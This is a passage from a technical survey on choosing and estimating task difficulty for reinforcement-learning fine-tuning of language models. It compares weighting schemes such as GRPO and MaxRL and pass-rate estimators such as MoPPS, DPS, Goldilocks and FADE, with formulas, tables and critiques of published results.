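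*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which puts much more weight on hard tasks. It approximately raises the average logarithm of the pass rate p, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average pass rate itself. Under MaxRL, going from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore counts as much as going from 0.5 to 1. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so MaxRL needs only a small change to GRPO, which is to divide each centred reward by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO.

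The approximation improves with more rollouts. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

where *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. An average over the successful responses in a group of N gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms, and the practical version, which also subtracts a baseline and skips groups without a success, covers N−1.

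The table compares these scores. For MaxRL it gives the mean absolute advantage, which is 2(1−p) in large groups.

| Pass rate | Reward variance | GRPO advantage, large groups | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | MaxRL advantage, large groups | MaxRL advantage, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
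| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Reward variance, the GRPO advantage and the chance of a mixed group all fall steadily as the pass rate moves away from 0.5 in either direction. If the pass rates are known, all three therefore rank tasks in the same order, and choosing the top hundred by any of them gives the same tasks. Their effects differ when a sampler draws tasks in proportion to them. Sampling by variance draws a task with a pass rate of 0.5 about 5.3 times as often as one at 0.05, while sampling by the GRPO advantage draws it 2.3 times as often. Ranking by item information can give a different order even with known pass rates, because item information also depends on discrimination.

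MaxRL instead favors harder tasks. In large groups, it gives a task with a pass rate of 0.05 nineteen times the average advantage of one at 0.95. The preference is milder with groups of eight, because two-thirds of the groups at 0.05 contain no success. At that group size, the average advantage peaks at a pass rate of about 0.26.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives GRPO's weight on the gradient of the pass rate p as 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is lowest at p = 0.5 and, as the paper points out, grows again for very easy tasks. The mean absolute GRPO advantage, by contrast, is highest at 0.5. These results don't contradict each other, because the weight and the advantage multiply different quantities. If an update shifts log-odds evenly, the pass rate changes in proportion to p(1−p), so it moves slowly near 0 or 1. Multiplying the weight by that factor gives √(p(1−p)), which is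 half the mean absolute advantage.

Experiments support weighting hard tasks more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a model with 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 rollouts per maze than RLOO did with 128. RLOO subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. On a small fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL was slower at first. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. On competition mathematics with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. The AI company Zyphra has since used MaxRL advantages to train a released model, but it changed many other things at the same time (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*).

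However, giving hard tasks more weight is not always better. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies a family of weights p^(−γ), in which γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 is maximum likelihood. In a group of 32 responses with one success, ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies the successful response's gradient by 1/32, MaxRL by 1, and γ = 2 by 16.5. The task's whole update then depends on one sampled response, so training reinforces that response's particular wording and false starts along with its right answer. Zheng shows mathematically that the best γ depends on this noise, on how easily each task's pass rate moves, and on the developer's chosen metric. Under Zheng's criterion, which compares steps of equal length and ignores noise, γ = 0 is best if the metric is the average pass rate, because ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient of that average, which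 is the direction of steepest increase. A larger γ helps when the metric gives more weight to rare successes.

### The arc on which GRPO's update is nearly even

Log-odds and pass rates are not the only possible scales. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, argue that GRPO has a natural scale of its own:

$$\psi = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The name comes from geometry. The point with coordinates √(1−p) and √p lies on a quarter circle of radius 1, because the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. As the pass rate p rises from 0 to 1, the point moves along the arc, and ψ is the distance it has covered, which goes from 0 to π/2, or about 1.57. At a pass rate of 0.5, the point is exactly halfway along the arc.

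Since dp/dψ = 2√(p(1−p)), the information that one attempt gives about ψ is

$$I(\psi) = \frac{4p(1-p)}{p(1-p)} = 4$$

at every pass rate. On this scale, no difficulty is more informative than any other. A hundred rollouts locate a task on the arc with a standard error of about 0.05 whether it is easy, middling or hard, as long as it is not too close to either end.

GRPO also gives tasks nearly equal weight along the arc. For large groups, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation turns the expected update into ∇p/√(p(1−p)). A small change in a task's position ψ on the arc changes its pass rate p by 2√(p(1−p)) times as much, so ∇p = 2√(p(1−p))∇ψ and the expected update is 2∇ψ. The factor of 2 is the same for every task, but tasks can still move different distances because ∇ψ depends on the task and the network.

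Real groups are finite, so when the pass rate is near 0 or 1, most of them have zero reward variance. The table gives exact values for groups of eight, with the update's strength shown relative to that of an infinitely large group. Values for pass rates above 0.5 mirror those below.

| Pass rate | Position on the arc | Chance of zero variance | Strength of GRPO's expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
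| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The strength of the expected update varies by only about a tenth between pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Towards 0 and 1, it falls more slowly than the share of mixed groups, those with both successes and failures. At a pass rate of 0.05, only a third of groups are mixed, but most of those contain a single success with a large advantage, so the expected update keeps more than half of its full strength. Updates at this pass rate are noisy, though, because they come from few groups and mostly from single responses.

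Okonkwo and colleagues bound the chance that all G attempts fail by e^(−Gψ²), and a matching bound covers the chance that all succeed. The two bounds are halves of bell curves centred on opposite ends of the arc, each with a standard deviation of 1/√(2G). For groups of eight, the standard deviation is 0.25. At that distance from the failure end, the pass rate is 0.06 and all eight attempts fail in about 60% of groups. For groups of 32, the standard deviation is half as large, and the corresponding pass rate is about 0.016.

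The arc also shows which difficulty suits which goal. Suppose a developer will let the finished model make k attempts at each problem and needs only one to succeed, as with a program that can try several solutions against a test suite. The goal is then pass@k, which equals 1−(1−p)^k. Its slope along the arc is

$$\frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{d\psi} = k(1-p)^{k-1}\cdot 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The factor (1−p)^(k−1) gives more weight to hard tasks, because extra attempts add little on a task the model usually solves. The square root gives more weight to tasks with p near 0.5. Their product peaks at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for a single attempt, 0.25 for two, 0.125 for four and 0.0625 for eight. GRPO's push is equally strong along the arc, apart from the weakening near the ends, so sampling tasks in proportion to this slope makes its expected update follow the gradient of pass@k except near those ends.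 If the developer instead needs all k attempts to succeed, the curve is mirrored and the peak lies at 1−1/(2k).

The targets hold only for GRPO's scale. On the log-odds scale, the slope of pass@k peaks at a success rate of 1/(k+1), which for k = 8 is 0.11 instead of 0.06. The targets also leave out the number of attempts needed to get a success. A task with a success rate of 0.0625 best suits pass@8, but about 60% of groups of eight attempts at it produce no update because every attempt fails.

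### Choosing a target difficulty means choosing an objective

The pass@k result is a special case of a more general one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several training algorithms with 0/1 rewards perform gradient ascent on an increasing function of the pass rate p, averaged over tasks. The function is p itself for plain policy gradients, close to log p for training only on correct responses, close to arcsin√p for GRPO, and close to the log-odds for a version that divides by the variance. Okonkwo and colleagues add that the sampler also changes this function, because drawing a task more often multiplies its expected update just as a larger advantage would.

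Under GRPO with uniform sampling and large groups, the implied objective weights the gradient of a task's pass rate, ∇p, by 1/√(p(1−p)). A small gain in pass rate on a task at p = 0.05 therefore counts 2.3 times as much as an equal gain on a task at p = 0.5. If a sampler instead draws tasks in proportion to p(1−p), the weight becomes √(p(1−p)), and the gain at 0.5 counts 2.3 times as much as the gain at 0.05. This reverses the developer's priorities between the two tasks, perhaps unintentionally, even though the loss function has not changed.

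Dynamic sampling discards zero-variance groups and draws replacements. Because the discarded groups contributed nothing to the expected update, this makes the step larger without changing its direction. A sampler that favors hard tasks and a loss such as MaxRL can optimize the same objective, but only the sampler can also avoid rollouts on tasks that would probably give zero variance, because the loss is applied after the rollouts are generated.

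How much the objective matters is debatable. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to the plain pass rate. They note that if the policy can represent a perfect solution to every task, all of these functions are maximized when every pass rate is 1. But training runs have finite budgets and stop well short of that point, so the weights determine which tasks improve first. In Okonkwo and colleagues' trials, moving a fixed target from 0.5 to 0.125 raised pass@16 and lowered pass@1, as the theory predicts.

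The best pass rate to train on therefore depends on the developer's algorithm and goal. A target of 0.5 suits a developer who uses GRPO and cares about success on the first attempt, while a lower target suits one who can check several attempts. This advice treats each task's gradient as separate from the others, a limitation that Okonkwo and colleagues acknowledge. A task far from the target may still be the best choice if it teaches a method that many other tasks need.

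### Bounds on the gradient and measured gains

Researchers often justify a preference for middling tasks with a theorem about the gradient. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, consider rewards of +1 and −1 and assume that M limits how strongly any response's probability, relative to the old policy, reacts to a change in the parameters. They prove that

$$\lVert \text{gradient} \rVert \le M s$$

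where s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. It is zero when all rewards agree and reaches 1 when half the attempts succeed.

The theorem proves that a task with no variance gives no gradient, but it does not establish Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the tasks with the highest variance are the most informative. For a perfectly balanced task, it allows any gradient between zero and M, and the gradients of different responses may largely cancel. A task with s = 0.5 and a gradient near its ceiling can therefore have a larger gradient than one with s = 1 and a gradient far below its ceiling. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for tasks of intermediate difficulty using a different quantity, the distance between the initial policy and the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the initial one. That distance is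 zero for tasks with a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1.

Size alone is also a poor guide, because a large gradient estimate can consist mostly of noise. The gradient's own signal-to-noise ratio compares the average update with its scatter between samples. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) cites experiments by Roberts and Tedrake from 2008 in which this ratio tracked learning performance under a fixed budget of evaluations. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, connect it to the pass rate. For N rollouts, with N at least 3, they bound the squared ratio by

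$$\text{SNR} < 4N\,p(1-p)$$

for pass rates below 1/4 or above 3/4. With 16 rollouts, the ceiling is about 3 at p = 0.05 and 0.6 at p = 0.01. The preprint has carried a notice since September 2025 that its authors are investigating an unspecified issue and that the conclusions may change.

A policy with a single parameter shows why such a bound has to exclude intermediate pass rates. Let the parameter be the log-odds of success, and use the exact pass rate as the baseline. At p = 0.5, the advantage and the log-probability gradient are both 0.5 for a success and both −0.5 for a failure. Their product is 0.25 in each case, so every rollout gives the same update and there is no noise. At other pass rates, the squared signal-to-noise ratio for one rollout is p(1−p)/(1−2p)², which is below 4p(1−p) only when p is below 1/4 or above 3/4. In a large network, responses with the same reward still have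 different gradients, which adds noise at every pass rate. The amount depends on the task and cannot be determined from p alone.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, compared gradient size with learning gain, which they defined as the average training reward over a window of steps after a given point minus the average over the window before it. They used GRPO to train three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of tasks. In one mixture, programming problems had squared gradients up to 15 times those of mathematics problems but were among the lowest in learning gain. In another, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times those of harder mathematics but improved least in the second half of training.

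The mean absolute advantage tracked gradient size within one kind of task, and gradient size tended to track learning gain, but neither relationship held across kinds of task. This fits the derivation above, in which p(1−p) is one of two factors. The other factor, a², describes how strongly a task responds to a change in the model. It may be fairly similar among mathematics problems but very different between mathematics and programming.

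Wu and colleagues also tried sampling kinds of task more often when their gradients were larger. Average test accuracy was lower than with uniform sampling in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points, and 0.9 points higher in the sixth. They conclude only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to where a model will improve, not that large gradients are harmful. Scores based on the pass rate are therefore safest for choosing among tasks of the same kind.

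A more direct approach is to score each task by how much the model improves on it. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) estimates this improvement from responses the old model has already written. For each response, it divides the updated model's probability by the old model's and multiplies this ratio by the advantage, here the reward minus its mean. It then averages the results over the responses. Suppose one of four attempts succeeded, so the advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. If the update made the success 1.2 times as probable and each failure 0.933 times as probable, the average is 0.05, an estimated rise in the pass rate from 0.25 to 0.30.

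Researchers have described both adaptive testing and adaptive task selection as *bandit* problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the payoff of each choice. In Sharpnack and colleagues' test, the payoff of an item is its Fisher information at the test taker's true ability, whereas in Gu and colleagues' method, the payoff of a task is the estimated improvement on it.

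The improvement score can credit the wrong task, because each update combines the gradients of all the tasks in the batch. A task may score well because of progress that came from other tasks, and a task that mainly helps others scores too low. The score is also available only after the model has trained on the task, so a selector still has to predict which tasks will be useful in the next batch. Scores based on the pass rate need only an estimate of how often the current model succeeds.

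## Estimating task difficulty while the model is changing

A selector that ranks tasks by pass rate needs a current estimate of that rate for every task in the pool, including tasks the policy has not attempted for hundreds of steps. Test designers calibrate a question bank before the test begins, but in training the policy keeps changing and each task gets only a few attempts.

In *FADE*, Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) adapted item response theory to this setting. They trained on 150,000 mathematics problems and used 256 per step, so the average problem came up once every 586 steps. With the 7,500 problems in MATH, it would come up every 29 steps, which is still slow for a policy that can master half its pool within 50 steps, as in Xu and colleagues' run.

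Each visit to a task gives only a rough estimate of its pass rate. If the true pass rate is 0.5, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of 0.18. Averaging several visits reduces this error but mixes in results from older versions of the policy. The only ways to avoid this trade-off are to run more rollouts from the current policy or to use evidence from other tasks.

| Basis of the estimate | Extra cost | Main weakness |
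|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts | Very high | Noisy if the groups are small |
| Moving average of a task's rewards | Almost none | Lags behind the policy |
| Beta distribution for each task | Almost none | Stays confident about tasks left untried |
| Model of how a task's state changes | Almost none | Few observed changes per task |
| Value model that reads the task | A second network to train | Blends tasks that look alike |
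| Other models' answers, or text features | One-time | Difficulty stays fixed |
| Shared skills plus task difficulty | One-time, small | Depends on what the text reveals about skills |

### Fresh rollouts and their price

The most direct way to estimate a task's difficulty is to run the current policy on it before deciding whether to train on it. Dynamic sampling does this implicitly by generating a whole group of rollouts for each task and discarding groups whose rewards have zero variance. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares dynamic and uniform sampling on MATH with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Dynamic sampling used 2.93 million rollouts and 89 hours, compared with 737,000 rollouts and 27 hours for uniform sampling over the same number of updates.

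Zhang and colleagues use fewer rollouts by splitting each group in two. The policy first makes four to eight attempts at a task, and only tasks that pass this screening get the rest of their rollouts. This leads to more mistakes, because a rare success often doesn't appear in so few attempts.

Another option is to rank every task by difficulty once, with the starting model, and keep that ranking. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) compared such a ranking with the difficulties measured with later checkpoints and found that the mismatch grew as training changed the model. It proposes re-ranking only the next batch of tasks, which takes far less compute than re-ranking the whole pool.

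### Estimates from each task's own history

Training produces rewards anyway, so the cheapest estimators reuse them. A moving average updates a task's estimated pass rate after each visit:

$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,\hat p_{\text{old}} + w\,\frac{s}{G}$$

Here s is the number of successes in a group of G rollouts, and w is the weight on the newest group. Suppose w is 0.25 and a task's pass rate jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. After four more visits, the estimate is only about 0.61. In Duncun and colleagues' experiments, a scheduler that used moving averages was designed to select tasks with a pass rate near 0.5. It concentrated its rollouts on tasks whose true rate was about 0.65, because the policy had improved since the last visit.

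A moving average gives no measure of its own uncertainty. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, address this with MoPPS, which keeps a Beta distribution over each task's pass rate. Its two parameters, α and β, act as running counts of successes and failures and usually start at 1. After each visit they become

$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s$$
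$$\beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + G - s$$

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past to keep. Suppose a policy solves a task in two of eight attempts and, at the next visit, in six of eight. With λ = 1 the estimated mean is 0.50. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.57, closer to the newest result.

MoPPS uses Thompson sampling to choose a batch. It draws one pass rate from each candidate task's distribution and selects the tasks whose draws are closest to 0.5. A task with little data has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes close enough to 0.5 for MoPPS to select it.

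The published algorithm applies the forgetting factor only when it visits a task. If all eight attempts fail on the first visit, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 9), and a draw from it falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only about 1% of the time. If the task isn't visited again, the distribution is the same 500 steps later, even if the policy has since learned to solve the task.

Qu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but the bound is loose. Applied over many steps, it settles above 0.5, while always guessing a pass rate of 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. The experiments give better evidence that the estimates are useful. The rank correlation between predicted and observed pass rates stayed above 0.5 across mathematics, number puzzles and geometry. A version that used only the starting model's pass rates did well early and then declined, which shows that the updates matter.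 MoPPS also helped when PPO used a single rollout per task instead of a group, raising accuracy on the number puzzles from 62.3% to 69.1%.

Mao and colleagues' method, DPS, predicts whether a group will be mixed instead of predicting the pass rate. It places each task in one of three states: all rollouts fail, some but not all succeed, or all succeed. For each task, it learns the probabilities of moving between these states from one step to the next, and it selects the tasks most likely to be in the middle state.

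A hypothetical example shows how DPS differs from MoPPS. Suppose a task with mixed results has an 80% chance of giving a mixed group again at the next step, and a task in either of the other states has a 10% chance of becoming mixed. After a mixed group, the predicted chance of another is 80%, but it falls to 66% if the task sits out one step and approaches one third over a long absence. DPS's predictions therefore become less certain for tasks that have not been sampled recently. DPS also gradually discounts the transitions it has learned, which brings neglected tasks back into consideration.

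Both methods come from overlapping teams at Tsinghua University, who report identical baselines. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Score, 1.5B model | Rollouts | Score, 7B model | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 48.6 | 737,000 | 59.3 | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0 | 2,933,000 | 62.4 | 1,147,000 |
| MoPPS | 51.8 | 737,000 | 62.2 | 287,000 |
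| DPS | 52.1 | 737,000 | 63.1 | 287,000 |

Predictions from past rewards therefore matched dynamic sampling with about a quarter of the rollouts. The saving in time was proportionally smaller, partly because better-trained models wrote longer responses. DPS took 32 hours on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 89 for dynamic sampling, and 39 hours on the larger model, compared with 73.

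DPS predicted best when it discounted older observations moderately, and worse when it weighted all past observations equally or used only the latest one. Splitting the middle state into finer bands of pass rate also made results worse, because each task then had too few observations per band. DPS therefore suits a developer who wants mixed groups, but it can't select for a particular pass rate such as 0.125.

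These results come from pools small enough for the model to attempt the same task more than once. In a pool of millions, most tasks have never been attempted. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenMathReasoning, which has over 3 million problems. At 16 problems per step for 17,000 steps, even a run that never repeated a problem would cover less than a tenth of them.

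### Difficulty from other models and from text

One can use item response theory to calibrate task difficulty in advance on other test takers. Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* with an "artificial crowd" of language models. They fine-tuned each model briefly, recorded which training examples it labelled correctly, and fitted the Rasch model to these results to estimate each example's difficulty. At the start of each epoch, the model being trained labels 1,000 random examples, and its results are used with their known difficulties to estimate its current ability on the same scale. It then trains on all examples no harder than its estimated ability.

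This solves half of the calibration problem, since 1,000 answers are enough to place the model relative to the whole pool. The method, PUDF, raised average accuracy by about one percentage point for each of three small models on a set of language-understanding tasks and cut training time by nearly half. Those times exclude building the crowd, which Meng and colleagues treat as a one-time step. However, the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from given answers. PUDF keeps every task that the model has at least an even chance of solving, including tasks it always solves, which would give no signal under GRPO.

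PUDF's crowd still has to attempt every task. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict difficulty from task descriptions instead. They fitted the Rasch model to the results of 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas including programming, web navigation and mathematics. They then trained a simple regression to predict each task's difficulty relative to the rest of its benchmark.

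The length of the description gave a rank correlation of only 0.09, and text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, gave 0.11. The best single group of features measured how uncertain a language model was about each next token in a written reasoning trace for the task, and it reached 0.19. All features together reached 0.40 on tasks from the benchmarks used to fit the regression and 0.23 on tasks from other benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the predictions take about 1/25 as many tokens as running agents ten times on each task.

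They also show why AUC, a common accuracy measure, can hide poor predictions. AUC here is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one. Giving all tasks the same difficulty still yields an AUC of 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task.

With a correlation of 0.40, the predictions could help sort new tasks before the policy first attempts them, but they are not accurate enough to replace rollouts. The predicted difficulty is also a fixed average over many agents. Turning it into a pass rate requires an estimate of the current policy's ability, and the policy may find different tasks hard than the agents did.

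### What a predicted pass rate of 0.5 can hide

Prompt curriculum learning (PCL), a method by Gao, Kim and colleagues, avoids fixed difficulty estimates by training a second language model alongside the policy. This value model reads a task and predicts the policy's pass rate on it, and it continues to train on each new group of rollouts. PCL selects tasks with predicted pass rates near 0.5, and it can score tasks that the policy has never attempted.

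Mahrooghi and colleagues point out a flaw in that target. Suppose the value model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of geometry problem, and the policy solves one kind 95% of the time and the other 5%. Predicting 0.5 for all of them minimizes the average squared error. PCL would then rank them all as ideal, although the policy's success rate isn't near 50% on any of them.

For tasks that look the same to the value model, let P be the true pass rate, μ its mean and τ² its variance from task to task. The average reward variance within a task is then

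$$\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2$$

In the geometry example, μ(1−μ) is 0.25 and τ² is 0.2025, so the true average is only 0.0475. A group of 16 rollouts has a 56% chance of being mixed, whereas a task with a real pass rate of 0.5 would almost always give a mixed group.

Uncertainty has the same effect on a per-task estimate. MoPPS gives an untried task a mean pass rate of 0.5, but because it treats every pass rate as equally likely, a group of eight is mixed with probability 0.78, compared with 0.99 if the pass rate were known to be 0.5.

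Mahrooghi and colleagues' method, Goldilocks, trains its second model to predict the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. In the geometry example, each observed group has a low standard deviation whether the policy mostly succeeds or mostly fails, so the prediction is low. The average standard deviation can't exceed half the chance of a mixed group, so an accurate prediction of 0.4 means that chance is at least 0.8.

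The predictor is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that trains on the 128 most recent problems. It scores eight random candidates and selects the highest-scoring one, but one time in five it picks a candidate at random. When training a 7-billion-parameter model, PCL kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did but produced many more zero-variance groups, as expected from the argument.

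On OpenMathReasoning, Goldilocks beat plain GRPO for all five models, by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points, while PCL did worse than plain GRPO for four of them. Both methods used one of their eight GPUs for the predictor, and the comparison accounts for this. On Polaris, a pool of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks again beat GRPO for all five models. MoPPS had data from more repeat visits to problems there and scored highest on the largest model, with 38.9% against 36.0% for Goldilocks. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the choice of target, because PCL kept most of its published settings and differed from Goldilocks in other ways.

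### FADE: fast ability and slow difficulty

Duncun and colleagues' method uses item response theory most directly. FADE, short for Factored Ability-Difficulty Estimation, predicts the log-odds that the policy solves task i as

$$\mu_i = z_i \cdot \theta - b_i$$

Here θ is a list of 32 skill levels, z_i is a list of 32 *loadings* that set how much each skill counts on task i, and b_i is the task's difficulty. With one skill and a loading of 1 for every task, this is the Rasch model. The loadings play the role of discriminations, but FADE computes them from the problem text before training instead of estimating them from right and wrong answers. A text encoder turns each problem into an embedding, and a principal component analysis reduces the embeddings to 32 uncorrelated coordinates, which are used as the loadings and stay fixed during training.

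In a GRPO run, Duncun and colleagues found that pass rates lost their correlation with earlier values within about 100 steps, while the order of difficulty within a topic persisted for several hundred. A tracker that estimates each task's pass rate separately discounts all old evidence at one rate. If that rate is high, the tracker loses the order of difficulty, and if it is low, the pass rates are outdated. FADE uses separate rates for ability and difficulty. It multiplies its old skill estimates by 0.82 at every step, so evidence about ability fades within a few steps. It discounts evidence about a task's difficulty by only 1.5%, and only when it visits that task.

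FADE updates its difficulty estimates slowly. If the policy memorizes the answer to a training task, the task becomes easier for it, and FADE's estimate lags behind this change, known as item parameter drift.

### How one batch changes other predictions

After each batch, FADE turns every task's results into an approximate measurement of its log-odds. For s successes in n rollouts, the measurement y and its precision ω are

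$$\omega = \frac{n}{2c}\tanh\frac{c}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{s - n/2}{\omega}$$

where c is the size of the log-odds that FADE had predicted. The formula comes from the Pólya–Gamma method, which replaces the logistic likelihood with a normal one. When the prediction is near zero, ω is n/4, so six successes in eight give a measurement of 1 and eight in eight give 2. The raw log-odds of a perfect group would be infinite.

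FADE then updates the skills. Let Σ be the uncertainty (covariance) of the skill estimates just before the batch and τ² the variance of a task's difficulty estimate:

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \sum_i \tilde\omega_i\, z_i z_i^{\top}, \qquad \tilde\omega_i = \frac{1}{1/\omega_i + \tau_i^2}$$

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \Sigma_{\text{new}} \sum_i \tilde\omega_i\, z_i\,(y_i + b_i - z_i\cdot\theta)$$

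The expression in the last brackets is the surprise, the measured log-odds minus the predicted ones. Each surprise moves the skills that the task depends on, and it counts for more when the task has many rollouts and a well-known difficulty. FADE then uses part of the remaining gap to correct the difficulties of the tasks in the batch:

$$b_{i,\text{new}} = b_i + \tau_{i,\text{new}}^2\,\omega_i\,(z_i\cdot\theta_{\text{new}} - b_i - y_i)$$

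For example, suppose there is only one skill, estimated at 0 with a variance of 0.5. Task A has a loading of 1 and an estimated difficulty of 0 with a variance of 1. The policy solves A in six of eight attempts, which gives a measurement of 1, while FADE predicted 0. One task's results can't show whether the policy is strong or the task is easy, so FADE adjusts both estimates, raising the skill to 0.25 and lowering A's difficulty to −0.50. Task B, with a loading of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0, was not in the batch, but its predicted pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55 because the skill estimate rose.

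Now suppose the batch contains 50 tasks like A, all with the same result. The 50 tasks are unlikely to all be easier than expected, so the estimated skill rises to 0.94 and each estimated difficulty barely changes. The predicted pass rate of task B rises to 0.68 without any rollouts on B. MoPPS and DPS would leave it unchanged or move it back towards their starting assumptions.

However, the published construction lacks the Rasch model's main parameter, a single ability that shifts the log-odds of every task equally. The procedure in the appendix centres the embeddings before extracting the 32 coordinates, so each coordinate averages zero over the corpus. Any change in the skills therefore raises some predicted log-odds and lowers others, and these changes cancel out over the whole pool. If the policy improved by one logit on every task, the skills could not represent the improvement, and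 the difficulties would have to change instead, one visited task at a time. Adding a coordinate that equals 1 for every task would fix this, but the equations do not include one.

### A bonus for uncertain tasks

To rank tasks, FADE combines the estimated chance of a mixed group with a term that grows with s², the variance of the predicted log-odds:

$$U = 1 - \hat p^{\,G} - (1-\hat p)^G + c_G\,\hat p(1-\hat p)\,s^2$$

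where

$$c_G = \tfrac{1}{2}G(G-1)\left[(1-\hat p)^{G-2} + \hat p^{\,G-2}\right]$$

The main text derives this from a second-order expansion of the chance of a mixed group and describes U as scoring the expected chance, but the sign is wrong for that. The chance of a mixed group is a concave function of the pass rate, so uncertainty about the pass rate lowers the expected chance, as in the geometry example. For a group of eight with an estimated pass rate of 0.5 and s² = 1, the chance at the estimate is 0.99 and the expected chance is about 0.91, but FADE's formula gives 1.21, which can't be a probability.

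The appendix finds a negative second derivative, then takes the absolute value and describes the result as an optimistic utility that encourages exploration. That reading makes sense, because trying an uncertain task yields information about it. In the ablations, removing the bonus lowered average benchmark scores by 0.7 points with each of two schedulers, so the bonus seems useful even though it does not estimate the quantity described in the main text.

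### How well FADE tracks and what it gains

Duncun and colleagues replayed a GRPO run and compared several estimators' predictions with reference pass rates from eight fresh rollouts on each of 2,048 problems. The *Brier score* is the average squared prediction error, so lower is better. Overhead is in A100 GPU hours.

| Estimator | Brier score | Rank correlation, first epoch | Rank correlation, whole run | Overhead |
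|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probing, 8 rollouts | 0.073 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 42.8 |
| FADE | 0.118 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| DPS | 0.164 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| PCL's value model | 0.201 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 6.9 |

FADE's lead over DPS is largest in the first epoch, when most problems have been visited at most once. By the third epoch, the rank correlations are 0.91 for FADE and 0.81 for DPS. The DPS figure needs some caution because Duncun and colleagues describe DPS as tracking a pass rate with a Beta distribution, whereas Mao and colleagues' method predicts three states.

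The Brier scores also do not fit their stated definition, the squared gap between a prediction and the reference rate. Two independent pass rates for the same task, each from eight rollouts, have an average squared difference of at most 0.0625, but fresh probing scores 0.073. The scores would make sense if each prediction was compared with single successes and failures, which are much noisier. In that case, FADE's typical error in the pass rate is about 0.23 and DPS's is about 0.31.

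The ablations suggest that the shared skills produce most of the gain. Without them, the Brier score rises to 0.161, close to that of DPS. Random loadings give 0.158, almost as bad, so the text embeddings must contain information about which problems improve together. Forcing ability and difficulty to share one memory gives 0.142, and removing the difficulties gives 0.139.

Duncun and colleagues tested the effect on training by swapping only the estimator in four existing schedulers. DAPO-Filter discards zero-variance groups, GRESO skips tasks based on their past rewards, and GVM gives more rollouts to tasks with uncertain outcomes. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which reached 37.0% with uniform sampling.

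| Scheduler | Own estimator | Best other estimator tested | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Filter | 38.8 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| PCL | 35.0 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| GRESO | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| GVM | 42.7 | 44.0 | 45.5 |

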